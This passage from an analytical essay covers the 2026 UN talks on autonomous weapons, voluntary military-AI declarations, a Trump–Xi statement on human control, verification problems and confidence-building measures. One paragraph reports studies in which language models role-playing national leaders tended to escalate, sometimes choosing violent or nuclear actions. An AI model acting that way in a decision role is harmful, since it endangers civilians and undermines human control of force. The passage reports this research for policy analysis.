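The most detailed account of the rest of the week comes from Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. Delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

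On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. According to talk in the corridors, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

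Other reports support the main points. Reuters describes hours of overnight argument about a few words. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The order of the drafts and the times come from Løvold, who was disappointed by the result but had little reason to invent such details.

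Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The wording of their successive mandates, two of which appear in United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025), shows how far the talks have moved.

| Year | What the members asked the experts to do |
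|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions related to the technology |
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

In the new mandate, "elaborate" is no advance on the 2021 wording, but "an instrument" is more definite than "possible measures". The verb does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. The mandate's bigger weakness is that it does not commit the members to a binding text, and any of them can still veto one in 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* quotes a diplomat who took some comfort that a protocol remained possible and the deadline was short.

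Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold writes that Russia and the United States both got what they wanted, and Reuters lists the United States with Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The Guardian, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, cites diplomats who said Russia deliberately dragged out the talks and acted in bad faith, while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept.

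These accounts are compatible, because a delegation can oppose binding rules and still negotiate in good faith. The United States had proposed a five-year timetable, and supporters of a treaty weakened their text partly to gain its support. Løvold names only Russia as objecting to the two o'clock draft, so the United States might well have accepted it. It would have conceded little by doing so, since the draft left open whether the instrument would be binding.

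Other countries may have been glad to let Russia do the blocking. According to the Guardian, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. This would be a marked change for Germany, whose incoming government had promised in 2021 to seek a binding ban. France's position is less clear, because it had told the September meeting that it could support a negotiating mandate, and HeadTopics reports that it was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding rules. The Guardian lists China and Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, though China's position is less surprising given how it defines autonomous weapons.

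### Voluntary declarations

While the CCW talks continued, some governments tried non-binding declarations. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Sixty countries, including the United States and China, promised to develop and use military AI in line with international law, according to Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat*. The hosts had not invited Russia. Israel attended but did not sign the statement. Critics objected that it left out AI-guided drones and the danger of escalation.

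Support from the great powers then declined. China did not endorse the document from the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024, and neither China nor the United States signed the one from the 2026 summit in Spain. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so neither holds back. The comparison fits binding limits better than these declarations, since a country gives up very little by signing a general promise to obey the law.

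The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems and to be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. These standards are sensible for an army that wants reliable weapons, and they may help allies work together, but they can do little about a rivalry with countries that have not endorsed them.

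### The Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the same week as the Geneva conference. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Bessent gave two descriptions of the agreement, first that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. The first version would affect every drone that picks its own target, but the second would affect almost none, because a single drone strike is not a major operation and no government is known to plan on letting software start one. American officials in Geneva said only that the two leaders had discussed the need for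 human control over autonomous weapons.

Bessent was also on television listing the achievements of a presidential trip, and he is not responsible for military policy. His account is reasonable evidence that the subject came up, but it doesn't reliably show what either army must now do differently.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden made a narrower and clearer commitment, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It concerned one decision that leaders already reserve for themselves, so both could accept it without changing their forces. A similar promise about conventional weapons would be much harder to keep, because armies decide to use them thousands of times a day.

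### Checking a software setting

Arms control depends heavily on whether each side can detect cheating. Suppose a state gains G if it breaks an agreement undetected and loses L if it is caught, and that the chance of detection is q. The state can expect to gain from cheating if (1 − q)G is greater than qL. A penalty just over one-ninth of the gain deters cheating when q is 90%, but the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain when q is 5%.

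Nuclear inspectors often managed to make q high. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. The missiles had different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell which type a missile was by measuring the neutrons it emitted.

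Inspectors have nothing comparable to measure in AI. The same drone can follow a truck its pilot has marked or search for targets by itself, and its parts look the same either way. An inspector could read the program, but the owner could replace it the next day by loading a new file. States would also be reluctant to show their software, because an enemy who understood it could learn to fool it. Fujimoto and Benz write that even with full access, researchers cannot yet explain a neural network's workings well enough to prove what it will do.

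Evidence is easier to find after an attack, as in Zaporizhzhia, unless the weapon's owner has encrypted its software. A record of what each weapon detected and did would help, but only if the owner kept it and was willing to show it. The loss of traceability from the experts' report is therefore more serious than it may appear.

Rules can still be useful when verification is weak. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and much of the law of war relies on training, military courts and the fear of retaliation or disgrace. Such rules work best when breaking them brings little military advantage. Blinding lasers probably offered little, but autonomy can keep drones working under jamming, which Ukraine and Russia both want.

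### Measures to build confidence

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for limits on military AI and governments could begin with confidence-building measures. These reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation, without limiting any weapon. Cold War examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow and a 1972 agreement on how American and Soviet warships should behave near each other. For AI, governments could explain how they test weapons, warn one another about exercises with uncrewed ships, or agree on whom to call after an accident. In September, the American delegate proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, and the Indian delegate suggested something similar.

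Such measures require neither an exact definition of an autonomous weapon nor inspections of software, the two hardest problems in the Geneva talks. They can also cover AI in command posts, which a treaty on weapons might leave out. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Most of their actions were peaceful, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. The models are now old, and role-play is a weak test of how an army would use such software, but Fujimoto and Benz report similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models.

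The main objection to confidence-building measures is that openness does not protect anyone from a weapon its owner admits to having. A hotline might stop an accident between two navies from becoming a war, but it would not have helped the people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Governments that dislike binding rules can also use voluntary exchanges to delay such rules. Confidence-building measures therefore make most sense for the United States and China, whose greatest danger is a clash neither wants, and much less sense for Russia and Ukraine, which are already at war.

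### A treaty outside the CCW

Many campaigners have given up on the CCW. They point to the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which groups of willing states negotiated elsewhere after consensus talks failed to produce a ban. The cluster munitions treaty took about 15 months from the first meeting to the final text. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch cited this timeline in arguing against the American five-year proposal, RBC-Ukraine reports. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by a vote, and its meetings are open to countries that never joined the CCW. On the last day in Geneva, Egypt's delegation protested loudly because the conference had shut some non-members out.

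Panama suggested using Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol. The 66 countries that Stop Killer Robots counted as willing to negotiate would be just enough, but some of them might not be willing to go around Russia and the United States. Opponents could also still insist that the conference adopt its text by consensus.

The usual objection is that a treaty would achieve little without the countries that make the weapons. Diplomats made this argument in 2021, and Singapore's delegate repeated it in September 2026. The record on landmines and cluster munitions has worsened since 2021, when Anews wrote that both were practically outlawed worldwide. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions, the United States supplied them to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.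 A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure in any country that expects to fight an army equipped with such weapons.

The objection that a treaty would have little effect without the great powers is weaker for cheap drones than for fighter jets. It would hold if only those powers could build autonomous weapons, but the parts for a simple version are on sale everywhere, so most of the 100 or so countries that want binding rules could build one. A treaty would commit them not to build or sell the kinds it banned, and to prosecute people on their territory who did. It would not stop Russia or the United States, and it would do little about armed groups that buy parts online and operate outside any government's control.
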